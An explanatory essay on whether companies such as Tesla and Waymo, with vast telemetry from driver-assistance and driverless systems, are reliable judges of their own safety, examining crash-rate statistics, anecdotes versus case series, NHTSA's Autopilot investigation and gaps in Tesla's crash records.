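# Does large-scale data make a company a reliable judge of the safety of its own automated systems?

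## The claim that the company with the most data knows best

Companies that run automated systems on a large scale, such as self-driving cars, driver-assistance software and chatbots, collect records of how those systems behave in use. Some argue that these records make them the best judges of how safe the systems are. Tesla made this argument in December 2023, in response to a Washington Post article about crashes involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), the company recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in the fourth quarter of 2022, and one per 1.40 million miles when its drivers were not using Autopilot. It put the 2021 figure for the United States at about one per 652,000 miles. The company wrote that the Post's cases were anecdotes from plaintiffs' lawyers and "not a substitute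 for rigorous analysis and billions of miles of data".

The article had appeared on 10 December under the headline "Tesla drivers run Autopilot where it's not intended – with deadly consequences". One of the Post's reporters told PBS that they had found eight fatal or serious crashes in which Autopilot was active on a type of road it was not designed for. The crashes dated from 2016 to 2023. According to VnExpress, the newspaper complained that Tesla had the technical means to restrict Autopilot by location but had made little use of them. *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot* (Hope, 2023) called Tesla's reply uncharacteristically robust for a company that had disbanded its press department.

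Tesla posted its reply on 11 December. The next day it filed a recall of every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. After discussions with the US road safety regulator, it had concluded that the system's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). The recall is consistent with the crash figures, since a system can have a low crash rate on average and still have a defect that kills people on particular roads. But within two days Tesla had both described its data as "incontrovertible" and conceded much of what the anecdotes had been about.

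The argument is older than this exchange, and Tesla still uses it. In a reply to a magazine story that Fortune (2016) carried, Tesla cited "a wealth of internal data" and over 100 million miles of Autopilot use without a confirmed death before the accident in dispute. Ten years later, its head of AI told investors that the company's driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026).

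### The systems and the measures

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, classed as Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. It steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. A driverless system, or Level 4, does all the driving without a supervising driver, but only within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. The crash record of a driver-assistance system reflects both the driver and the software, because an alert driver prevents some crashes the software would have caused, and a careless driver causes some in situations the software was never meant to handle. A driverless system's crash record doesn't depend on how well someone supervises it from the driver's seat.

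Tesla operates both kinds. The larger business is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which customers use in their own cars. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that FSD "does not make the vehicle autonomous". FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results. Electrek had reported in May that customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with it. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones where its taxis run.

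Those taxis are part of Robotaxi, Tesla's driverless service. They run without a supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida, but with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its fleet of about 1,300 vehicles had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised miles. At the end of September, the unsupervised total was nearly 2 million.

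Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, ran a driverless taxi service in 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its fleet has about 4,000 vehicles, and it wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Waymo reports on its public safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Which company "has the most data" depends on which miles are counted. Tesla's customers have driven about 37 times as far with FSD as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver, but Waymo had more than a hundred times as many unsupervised miles as Tesla reported three months later.

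Both companies receive their records mainly as telemetry, data that a vehicle sends automatically to its maker. Miles measure exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur. Dividing crashes of a stated kind by miles gives a crash rate, and the human crash rate with which a company compares its own is the benchmark. Tesla's 2023 figures are instead given as miles per crash. Its figure for drivers using Autopilot, one crash per 4.85 million miles, equals 0.21 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 for Tesla drivers without Autopilot and 1.53 for the country. Waymo recommends reporting crashes per million miles because distances between crashes are hard to compare by eye. A system that goes from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash has cut its crash rate by a quarter, while one that goes from 250,000 to 500,000 has halved it, though both gained 250,000 miles.

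In the United States, companies must also give the government some of their crash records. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required reports under its Standing General Order. The current version, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators but not to private car owners. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at impact or during the 30 seconds before.

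- For driver assistance, the company must report within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if an airbag inflated, or if the crash involved a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- For driverless systems the same rule applies, and it extends to crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object.

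The company's five days to report a crash start when it has notice of it. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, as telemetry does, even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA expects around 3,700 driver-assistance reports and 5,400 driverless ones a year. It does not collect mileage with them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

### The argument in six premises

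Tesla's reply was a piece of public relations and nobody should expect it to set out every step. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The company sees more use of its system than anyone else does.
2. Its records include the harms that matter.
3. It has enough data to measure how often those harms occur.
4. It compares its system fairly with the alternative, usually human driving.
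5. Its past results apply to the system that is in use now.
6. It analyses the data competently and reports the results faithfully.

The company with the most data is the best judge of how safe its system is, and critics who have only individual cases should defer to it.

Tesla made some of these steps openly in its 2023 reply. By citing "billions of miles", it claimed both that it sees the most use and that it has seen enough of it. By citing "rigorous analysis", it claimed that the comparison was fair and the work was good. Readers had to supply the other steps themselves. For instance, the detailed figures were already a year old when Tesla published them. It said that recent data were "even more compelling", with Autopilot about ten times safer than the US average, and promised the details later.

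All six premises have to hold. If one fails, the company may still be right about the safety of its system, but the size of its data set is no longer a reason to think so.

More data fixes only some of these failures. It helps when a company has driven too few miles. Tesla's own 2023 figure for ordinary American driving was one crash every 652,000 miles, so a crash-free record over its 380,000 driverless miles was weak evidence of safety. Waymo, with hundreds of millions of miles, doesn't have this problem. But if a company's records miss a certain kind of crash, they will still miss it at ten times the mileage, and an unfair benchmark will still be unfair. A bigger fleet then gives a more precise version of the wrong number, and the precision makes it look more trustworthy than it is. More miles also don't help if they come from software that the company has since replaced, or if it publishes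 only the flattering results. Scale, which companies stress, directly supports only two of the six steps: that the company sees the most use and that it has enough data.

How much an error matters depends on its size. By Tesla's 2023 figures, the national crash rate was 7.4 times the Autopilot rate, so even a fairly large error could leave Autopilot with the lower rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Tesla had recorded only half of the relevant Autopilot crashes. The ratio would fall to 3.7. If drivers also used Autopilot mostly on roads where everyone crashes half as often, it would fall to about 1.9. If the national figure also included milder crashes than Tesla's did, and was twice as high as a comparable figure as a result, the gap would disappear. None of these errors alone would have overturned the claim. Correcting an error can also strengthen the company's claim. Human drivers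 do not report all of their crashes to the police, so a benchmark built on police records makes them look safer than they are. In either case, someone has to check each step and estimate how far off it is.

### Access, accuracy and credibility

"We have the data" can mean three things, and companies tend to slide from one to another.

The claim can mean that the company has the best access to evidence, and in that sense it is strong. In the notes to its current safety statistics, Tesla describes a US fleet of over three million vehicles that covers more than 30 billion miles a year, and it can compare cars on FSD with cars under manual control through "the same telemetry pipelines". No university or insurer can assemble comparable data from outside. But NHTSA checks company reports against police reports, news stories and complaints from car owners, some of which may describe events that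 the company's own systems never registered.

Knowing best can mean judging accurately, so that the company draws the right conclusions from its data. Access to the data helps, as do engineers who understand what each logged signal means. But accuracy also depends on how the company defines a crash, which benchmark it chooses, and how hard it looks for unwelcome results. An outsider with poorer data and no stake in the answer could judge a given question more accurately. Whether outsiders actually do so is an empirical matter, and the answer may differ between companies.

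Saying that a company "knows best" can also mean that it is credible, so that other people have good reason to believe it. A company can be right without giving outsiders a way to check. Waymo has partly provided one by publishing its miles by location and the identification numbers of the federal crash reports it counted, so a sceptic can redo the calculations. Tesla's 2023 reply gave three averages and promised more. The averages may have been sound, but a reader in December 2023 could not have checked them.

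Access differs from the other two because a company can share it. If a regulator with a copy of the logs would reach the same verdict as the company, the company's advantage comes from having the logs, which is as much a reason to share them as to defer to the company.

### Judging safety and improving it

A company can also use its data to make a system safer, which is a different task from judging how safe it is. One event may be enough to make an improvement. An engineer who sees in a log that the software misread a lane marking can correct the fault without knowing how many miles the fleet drove that month. Judging safety requires the number of miles driven, a reasonably complete count of crashes and a baseline for comparison.

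Statements about mileage often blur the difference between having enough data to build a system and knowing how safe it is. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company needed roughly 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, having earlier suggested 6 billion, as Electrek reported. He was describing the data needed to build the system. The fleet passed 10 billion miles in the spring, but that total did not show how safe the software had become. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence in support of regulatory exemptions for FSD, describes nearly 2 billion miles from 2025 as a "statistically robust evidence base". The number of miles affects how precisely Tesla can measure a rate, but does not establish whether it has measured the right one.

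Waymo decides whether a new version of its system is safe enough before releasing it, and uses its published crash statistics as a check afterwards. The decision rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before release, the new version has done little or no driverless driving on public roads, so even the company with the longest record has to reason from tests and from earlier software.

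### What would count as a reliable advantage

Companies clearly know a great deal about their own products, but people disagree about how much weight their safety verdicts deserve. A company is a reliably better judge of safety if it is right more often than a regulator, an insurer or an independent researcher would be, and if this holds across companies, not only in the best case. Being right here means being right about claims that could turn out false, such as that a system causes fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the same roads, or that the latest update did not make it worse.

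The claim that the company with the most data knows best requires only that the company be a better judge than the alternatives, not that it be infallible. A regulator that has 9,000 crash reports a year but no mileage data is a weak alternative on some questions. But the claim must also hold across companies, which is a harder requirement to meet. Regulators and the public have to decide how far to trust a company's account before they know whether that company is careful. Waymo's openness is evidence only about Waymo, while a policy of deferring to whoever has the data would apply to all 106 companies under the federal order, including those that publish nothing.

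## What an anecdote can show and what only a measured rate can

When Tesla contrasted "anecdotes" with "billions of miles of data", it left out much of the evidence that safety regulators use, such as case series. An anecdote is a report of one or a few events that came to attention by an unknown route, with no count of the cases in which nothing happened. A case series is a set of events that someone has collected and examined by a stated rule, but it also lacks a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. A measured rate, such as crashes per million miles, divides the number of events by the exposure.

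Medical researchers often confuse case series with studies that yield a rate. Mathes and Pieper (2017), in *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews*, tell them apart by how the researchers chose their subjects. Researchers can calculate a risk if they start with everyone who took a drug and then see who fell ill, but not if they start with the people who fell ill, because they don't know how many others took the drug and stayed well. A study of twenty patients chosen for having had the treatment yields a rate even if it describes them one by one. A thousand crash reports don't yield a rate, even in a table, because they include only the trips that ended in a crash.

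In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's opening notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four incidents and an estimated fleet of 1,000 cars. Dividing four by 1,000 doesn't give the rate of speeding, because nobody counted the school zones the cars passed through at the legal speed or the times they sped off camera.

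A lawsuit can reveal much more than a video about what happened in a crash, because lawyers can obtain vehicle logs and sworn testimony. But it is still an anecdote and doesn't show how often such crashes happen, because a crash reaches court only if someone was badly hurt, there was somebody to sue and a lawyer thought the case worth taking.

An owner's report of 1,000 trouble-free miles is technically a rate, zero crashes in 1,000 miles, but it is almost worthless as evidence. At the US average that Tesla quoted, one crash per 652,000 miles, a car has a 99.8% chance of covering 1,000 miles without crashing. A car ten times as likely to crash would still have a 98.5% chance, and a car a hundred times as likely would have an 86% chance. These reports are also a biased sample, because they leave out owners who crashed before reaching 1,000 miles.

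NHTSA's file of crashes reported under the Standing General Order is a case series, with a stated rule for which crashes to include but no mileage. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that one company may report more crashes than another but also operate more vehicles over many more miles. Anyone who obtains the mileage can calculate a crash rate from the file. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo volunteers its mileage, which is why the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for its competitors.

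### Why more videos can mean a safer fleet

The number of failures that the public sees depends on three quantities:

*videos = miles driven × failures per mile × share of failures that someone films and posts*

A viewer can't calculate failures per mile from videos of failures, because the videos don't show the total miles driven and nobody knows what share of failures they include.

If someone filmed every visible failure, a large fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and fails once per million miles would produce four videos a week. A small fleet that drives 40,000 miles a week and fails once per 40,000 miles would produce one. Someone who judged by the videos would think the large fleet was four times as bad, even though the small fleet fails 25 times as often per mile.

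The trend over time can be just as misleading. If the large fleet grows tenfold and its engineers halve its failure rate, it will produce 20 videos a week instead of four, and the system will seem to the public to be getting worse when it is improving. The small fleet also benefits from chance. If it averages one failure a week, it will have none in more than a third of weeks, and its owner can truthfully report each of those weeks as failure-free.

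Unequal attention can make the comparison even more misleading. If people film all of the large fleet's failures but only a quarter of the small fleet's, because fewer passengers and bystanders are there to see them, the small fleet produces about one video a month. The large fleet, though safer, then looks 16 times as bad. The bias could just as well run the other way, if reporters follow a new service and ignore an established one. Viewers can't correct for this without knowing how the videos came to light. The uneventful trips needed for the denominator are even harder to count from memory. The World Economic Forum's *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?* (2018) points out that people quickly forget non-events, if they notice them at all.

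Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* for Bloomberg, observed that self-driving cars make mistakes a person would not, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply in The Argument, raised the question of how often this happens compared with how often the car avoids a danger that a person would not, which the examples don't show. It also objected to treating all companies alike. Small private planes crash far more often than airliners, so a small plane's crash is no evidence about a Boeing 737, and a video of one operator's car making a mistake is equally poor evidence about another operator's cars.

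Death counts need a denominator just as videos do, even though they feel harder to dismiss. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who thinks it odd that tests of self-driving cars continue after "so many deaths", when a drug trial would have stopped. But in a large cancer drug trial, patients die both with and without the new treatment, and researchers compare the two groups before deciding whether to stop. A count of deaths involving self-driving cars needs the same kind of comparison before it can justify stopping the tests on grounds of overall risk.

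### What a single case can establish

Anecdotes are still useful because one genuine case proves that a failure is possible, no matter how many miles are driven safely. A well-documented case may also show how the failure happened, which helps investigators decide where to look for more.

Medicine has long experience with this kind of evidence. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) argues for taking doctors' reports of individual cases seriously. Such reports had prompted most, if not all, of a series of drug withdrawals in the preceding years. The paper cites a review of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects, 35 of which later research showed to be clearly correct. That is a surprisingly good record, but physicians have usually ruled out some other explanations before they write up a suspected side effect, unlike a passer-by who records an incident on a phone.

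Vandenbroucke also describes a rule of thumb from research on toxic workplaces. People tend to notice a new hazard unaided only when one doctor or agency sees at least four cases within a fairly short time and the hazard makes the harm at least four times as likely. Anecdotes are therefore good at exposing strange failures but very poor at exposing modest increases in ordinary ones. If a software update made rear-end collisions 20% more common, each collision would still look like any other on video, and only a measured rate could reveal the increase.

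Case reports can also accumulate when there is no hazard. In 1888 a doctor described aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and pregnancy went onto the list of possible causes. More such reports followed over the next century. But Vandenbroucke and his colleagues came to doubt the link because there were so few cases compared with the enormous number of women who had been pregnant in that time.

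In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation into how Tesla's FSD copes when its cameras cannot see well. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect that road conditions had impaired its view or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and involves nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. Nine crashes are far too few to estimate a rate, but they were enough to reveal one way the software fails and to help the agency decide which of the company's records to request.

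A petition covering an estimated 2.2 million Teslas blamed sudden acceleration on a flaw in the cars' electronics. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, reported in December that NHTSA had reviewed the incidents, found no evidence that the alleged flaw had caused them and denied the petition.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot (file number EA22002) is the fullest example of how a few odd crashes can lead to a finding. It began in August 2021 after what NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) calls "an accumulation of crashes" in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which announced the company's later recall, lists eleven such incidents at the start of the investigation.

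NHTSA widened the inquiry from crashes involving emergency vehicles to any crash in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and it reviewed 956 of them. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators examined onboard video, data recorders and vehicle logs in depth. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows.

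| What investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Evidence did not allow a conclusion | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
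| Crash involved the test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its finding on the 467 crashes in the top three rows and set the remaining 489 aside. Sorting crashes this way turns a collection of anecdotes into a case series, and here it reduced the headline numbers considerably. PBS News Hour's *The self-driving safety concerns that led to Tesla recall* (2023), broadcast the day after the recall, reported that about 40 of nearly 1,000 crashes had been fatal. NHTSA's table lists 29 fatal crashes, and only 13 of those are in the categories the agency used for its finding against Autopilot.

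Those 13 were all frontal collisions. The 211 crashes of that type killed 14 people and injured 49. Investigators had enough data on 109 of them to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Yet in the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. In July 2023, for instance, a Model Y on a rural highway in Virginia drove into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

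The drivers in these crashes had passed Autopilot's checks on whether they were paying attention. This matters more than the crash totals because it shows that a driver could pass the checks without watching the road.

The accidental switch-offs exposed another weakness in the design. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept controlling the speed, and some drivers apparently didn't realise they now had to steer. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined in depth, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' systems, which paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves.

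NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, concluded that Tesla had paired weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to turn on. It called this a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency relied on how the crashes happened, its own tests of the cars and the design of rival systems. It stated that it had not relied on a "simplistic crash rate comparison" with other manufacturers, partly because gaps in Tesla's telemetry left the true rate uncertain.

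The case series doesn't show that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it, because it leaves out crashes that drivers or software avoided. The 59 late reactions alone don't prove that Autopilot made anyone less attentive, because people who steer for themselves also hit things they had time to see, and NHTSA gave no matching figure for them. The evidence for a defect is stronger than the evidence that Autopilot caused inattention, since it rests on what the controls allowed.

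Tesla did not accept the analysis. In its recall report, it wrote that it was "not concurring" with NHTSA but agreed to the recall to resolve the matter. It agreed on 5 December 2023, six days before it dismissed the Washington Post's cases as anecdotes. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had fixed the problem (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It based the new investigation on its preliminary tests and on 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software.

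### When a regulator needs a rate

Under American law, NHTSA could find a defect in Autopilot without knowing how often it crashed. In guidance on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) explained that the courts consider a vehicle defective if it has a "significant number of failures", which need only be more than a trivial number, not a large percentage. The failure rate is one consideration, along with the severity of the harm and the importance of the part. If engineers know the cause of a hazard, the agency doesn't have to analyse the failure record. NHTSA also holds that a known hazard in software can be a defect before anything has gone wrong on the road.

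A rate still matters when the harm is slight. NHTSA also investigated Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone, after reports of crashes. It found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, and closed the case in April 2026. According to Electrek's account of the closing document, it did so because incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions and mostly involved scraped cars, parking gates and bollards. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported no injuries or deaths. Tesla had also issued six software updates by then. There were nearly eight times as many Smart Summon incidents as crashes in the query about the Autopilot recall, so the agency clearly did not base its decision on the count. It added that closing the case did not establish that there was no defect.

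### What follows if critics have only anecdotes

Critics who have only anecdotes cannot say how often a company's system crashes. But whether the company's own figure is right depends on which crashes it recorded and what it compared them with, not on the quality of the criticism. The operator of the small fleet in the example above could correctly complain that its critics had only one video a week, but its cars would still fail 25 times as often as its rival's.

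Even a correct average may not show where a system is dangerous. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on every kind of road. A driver-assistance system crashes 0.2 times per million miles on motorways, which account for 99% of the miles driven with it, and five times per million miles on roads with cross traffic, which account for the other 1%. Its average is about 0.25, so its maker can truthfully call it four times as safe as a human driver, even though it is five times as dangerous on roads with cross traffic. If the maker blocked it there and people drove those miles themselves, total crashes would fall by about a sixth.

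The dispute between Tesla and the Post was of this kind. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Washington Post Challenges Tesla on Autopilot*, Tesla states in its manual that Autopilot is for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on anywhere, while other car makers often limit where their systems work. An average over all roads cannot show whether Tesla should have imposed such a limit. If the Post had claimed that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, Tesla's objection would have been good, since eight crashes over seven years cannot support that claim.

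The more useful part of Tesla's reply dealt with one fatal crash that had led to a lawsuit. The company wrote that the driver had been pressing the accelerator to hold 60 miles an hour, and that the car had displayed a warning that it would not brake. He had also testified that he knew he was responsible. This is a serious answer to the charge that Autopilot caused the crash. But Tesla also wrote that Autopilot had limited the car's speed to 45 miles an hour because of the type of road, and that the driver had run a stop sign. Autopilot was therefore operating on a road with a stop sign, which was what the Post had complained about.

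Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't show how often its cars illegally pass stopped school buses. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls for a separate comparison with human drivers on that failure. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will judge each dramatic crash by asking whether a human driver would have done better. A society that strictly applied that test could reject a system that saves lives on balance. But the question has an answer in individual cases, and NHTSA tried to find it by measuring how long each hazard was visible.

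Supporters of a system tell anecdotes too, and critics who dismiss them can look inconsistent. In *When it comes to patient safety, anecdotes are often all we have*, Ernst quotes a chiropractor who accused him of giving great weight to stories of patients harmed by chiropractic and none to stories of patients it had helped. The two kinds of story are equally poor evidence of how often something happens, because they lack a denominator and reach the public by an unknown route. But a single story of harm can prove that a particular failure is possible. A crash into a parked fire engine proves that the car can hit one, whereas an uneventful drive proves only that uneventful drives are possible, which nobody disputed.

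Even a favourable story can point engineers to a problem. During the row over the Post's article, an owner wrote in Torque News' *Article Against Tesla Autopilot* that Autopilot "hardly ever causes me an issue" when used correctly, but also mentioned that it kept slowing from 70 to 50 miles an hour on one stretch of freeway near home. The praise adds almost nothing to the evidence on Autopilot's safety, but an engineer could go to that stretch of road and find out why the car slows down.

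## What a fleet's records leave out

A company's records can miss crashes, miles or both. Coverage is the share of relevant events that a data source records. Tesla's coverage matters a great deal to its argument because the company relies on signals from cars that its customers own and can have repaired wherever they choose.

### From the impact to the published figure

Tesla's figures can include only crashes that the car's sensors register. On its Article 39 page, Tesla defines a collision as an event that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, or that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It calls the collision major if a restraint fires and minor if not. Hard braking can't reach the speed threshold, since even on a dry road it slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time. Most scrapes won't reach it either, which is reasonable in a measure of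 serious crashes.

The threshold is poorly suited to detecting crashes with people outside the car. When a two-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, it loses about 4% of its speed. At 50 km/h that is less than 2 km/h, under a quarter of the loss the definition requires. Such a crash may still register if it fires the device in the bonnet that softens blows to pedestrians. But Tesla acknowledges in the notes to its safety statistics that federal records of fatal crashes include some "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types".

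A collision is also missing from the records if the car doesn't log it. Tesla's oldest cars, which lack active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, log a collision only if an airbag deploys. From January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 189 major collisions and no minor ones for these cars in about 161 million miles in North America. Newer Teslas under manual control had roughly three minor collisions for every major one, so the older cars probably had several hundred unrecorded minor collisions. Tesla discloses this gap and says it excludes the older cars from comparisons that depend on such collisions.

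Next the car has to send its report, which requires a mobile signal and an antenna that still works after the impact. In its 2024 summary of the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA concluded that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. The agency had found crashes that telemetry never reported to the company. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Tesla concedes in its safety report that poor connectivity and damage may affect the data it captures, as two senators pointed out in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

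These losses affect the count of crashes more than the count of miles. A car sends in its mileage over months and years, so Tesla already has nearly all of its miles by the time the car is wrecked. But the wreck can stop the car from sending data about the crash.

NHTSA found that, even with a good connection, Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the bonnet device had fired. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla may have received data on more than 18% of Autopilot crashes, because pre-tensioners fire in some crashes where airbags don't, and crashes on Autopilot may be more violent than average. The finding concerns crashes before the 2023 recall, and Tesla now also publishes a rate for minor collisions.

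Police records also miss many crashes. Tesla cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. It also notes that about 72% of police-reported crashes involve only property damage. If police hear of every airbag crash, these figures imply that airbags deploy in only about 8% of all crashes. The rate of airbag crashes is still a sound measure of those crashes, which matter more, but it doesn't show whether a system has more or fewer of the other 92%.

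### Whether the software was driving, and who was hurt

Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision. Tesla reasons that drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over, so a crash just after they do should still count. The federal reporting order uses a 30-second window, in which a car at 65 miles an hour covers nearly 900 metres. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and that Tesla's window therefore leaves out crashes to which FSD contributed.

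Neither window is obviously right. Thirty seconds is long enough to include a crash in which the driver switched FSD off, left the motorway and ran a red light. Five seconds is much stricter on Tesla than counting only crashes in which FSD was on at impact, but it might still miss some crashes. In NHTSA's Autopilot review, up to 12 of the 55 crashes that followed an accidental steering override happened too late for the five-second rule to count them. In most other kinds of crash, the software probably stays on until closer to impact, so the rule would miss a smaller share. Tesla could largely settle the question by publishing its count under both windows, since it already has to identify the more serious crashes that happen within 30 seconds of FSD being on for its federal reports.

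A crash outside the window presumably counts as a manual one, which affects the FSD rate much more than the manual rate. In the first ten months of 2025, Tesla recorded 382 major collisions with FSD on its latest hardware in North America and 12,668 in manually driven cars with active safety features. Moving 38 collisions from one group to the other would change the FSD rate by 10% and the manual rate by only 0.3%.

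Tesla's published figures don't include injuries or deaths. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, Tesla says that drivers report injuries inconsistently and that health privacy laws put other information out of its reach. It prefers measures that cars can generate automatically, and calls airbag deployment a "reliable proxy for collision severity" (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla has a point about the difficulty of collecting injury data, since an airbag sensor can't detect whether anyone was hurt. But Koopman replies that Tesla must report known injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway, that it can count the lawsuits, and that its own insurance business could supply a sample of outcomes. Tesla could publish a count of deaths and label it incomplete, which would be more informative than no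 count.

Over several months, Tesla and the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, audited Tesla's 2024 and 2025 collision data. They removed duplicates, verified whether FSD or a person had been driving, and confirmed the collisions against telemetry records. This should catch errors in the data on collisions Tesla knew about, but it cannot find a crash that is missing from the telemetry records.

Tesla has a better answer to these gaps: it compares FSD with manual driving in the same fleet, using the same telemetry. If telemetry loses a tenth of the crashes in both groups, the ratio between their rates stays the same. On motorways, FSD's rate of major collisions was 55% of the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. For lost reports alone to explain that gap, Tesla would have had to miss 45% of the FSD collisions even if it missed none of the manual ones. Broken antennas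 are very unlikely to cause such a large difference between the two groups.

The answer is incomplete because the five-second rule applies only to FSD, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Even if records are lost equally across the fleet, the losses can still skew Tesla's comparisons with national figures, which come from other sources. Tesla could also have records of nearly all its major collisions but miss many of the fatal ones. If one major collision in 100 is fatal, and damage prevents half of the fatal ones and no others from being reported, Tesla would have records of 99.5% of its major collisions but only half of its fatal ones.

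### Customers' cars and company-owned taxis

Most other makers of driver-assistance systems know less than Tesla does. In an FAQ that drivers quoted in a forum thread started by an owner called REM, Tesla says that its rivals largely receive no data from a crash until a customer "tells them or sues them". NHTSA similarly found that most of the companies it asked relied on customers' claims, followed by an inspection or a request for information. Tesla says this is why it reports more crashes than all of them combined, but NHTSA concluded that telemetry only partly accounted for the difference. Tesla's coverage is still probably the best among makers of driver-assistance systems.

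A robotaxi operator is in a stronger position to record its crashes because it owns every car, charges and cleans them at its own depots, and can inspect each one for damage. Staff can find a dent that no sensor registered, and if a crash destroys a car's antenna, they will soon notice that the car hasn't come back. The operator also knows its mileage and doesn't need a rule for deciding whether a human or the software was driving. According to Electrek, Waymo and the other driverless operators except Tesla have long filed several paragraphs about each crash. In its research, Waymo also counts crashes by the harm to people, such as serious injuries and injuries to pedestrians, Axios reported.

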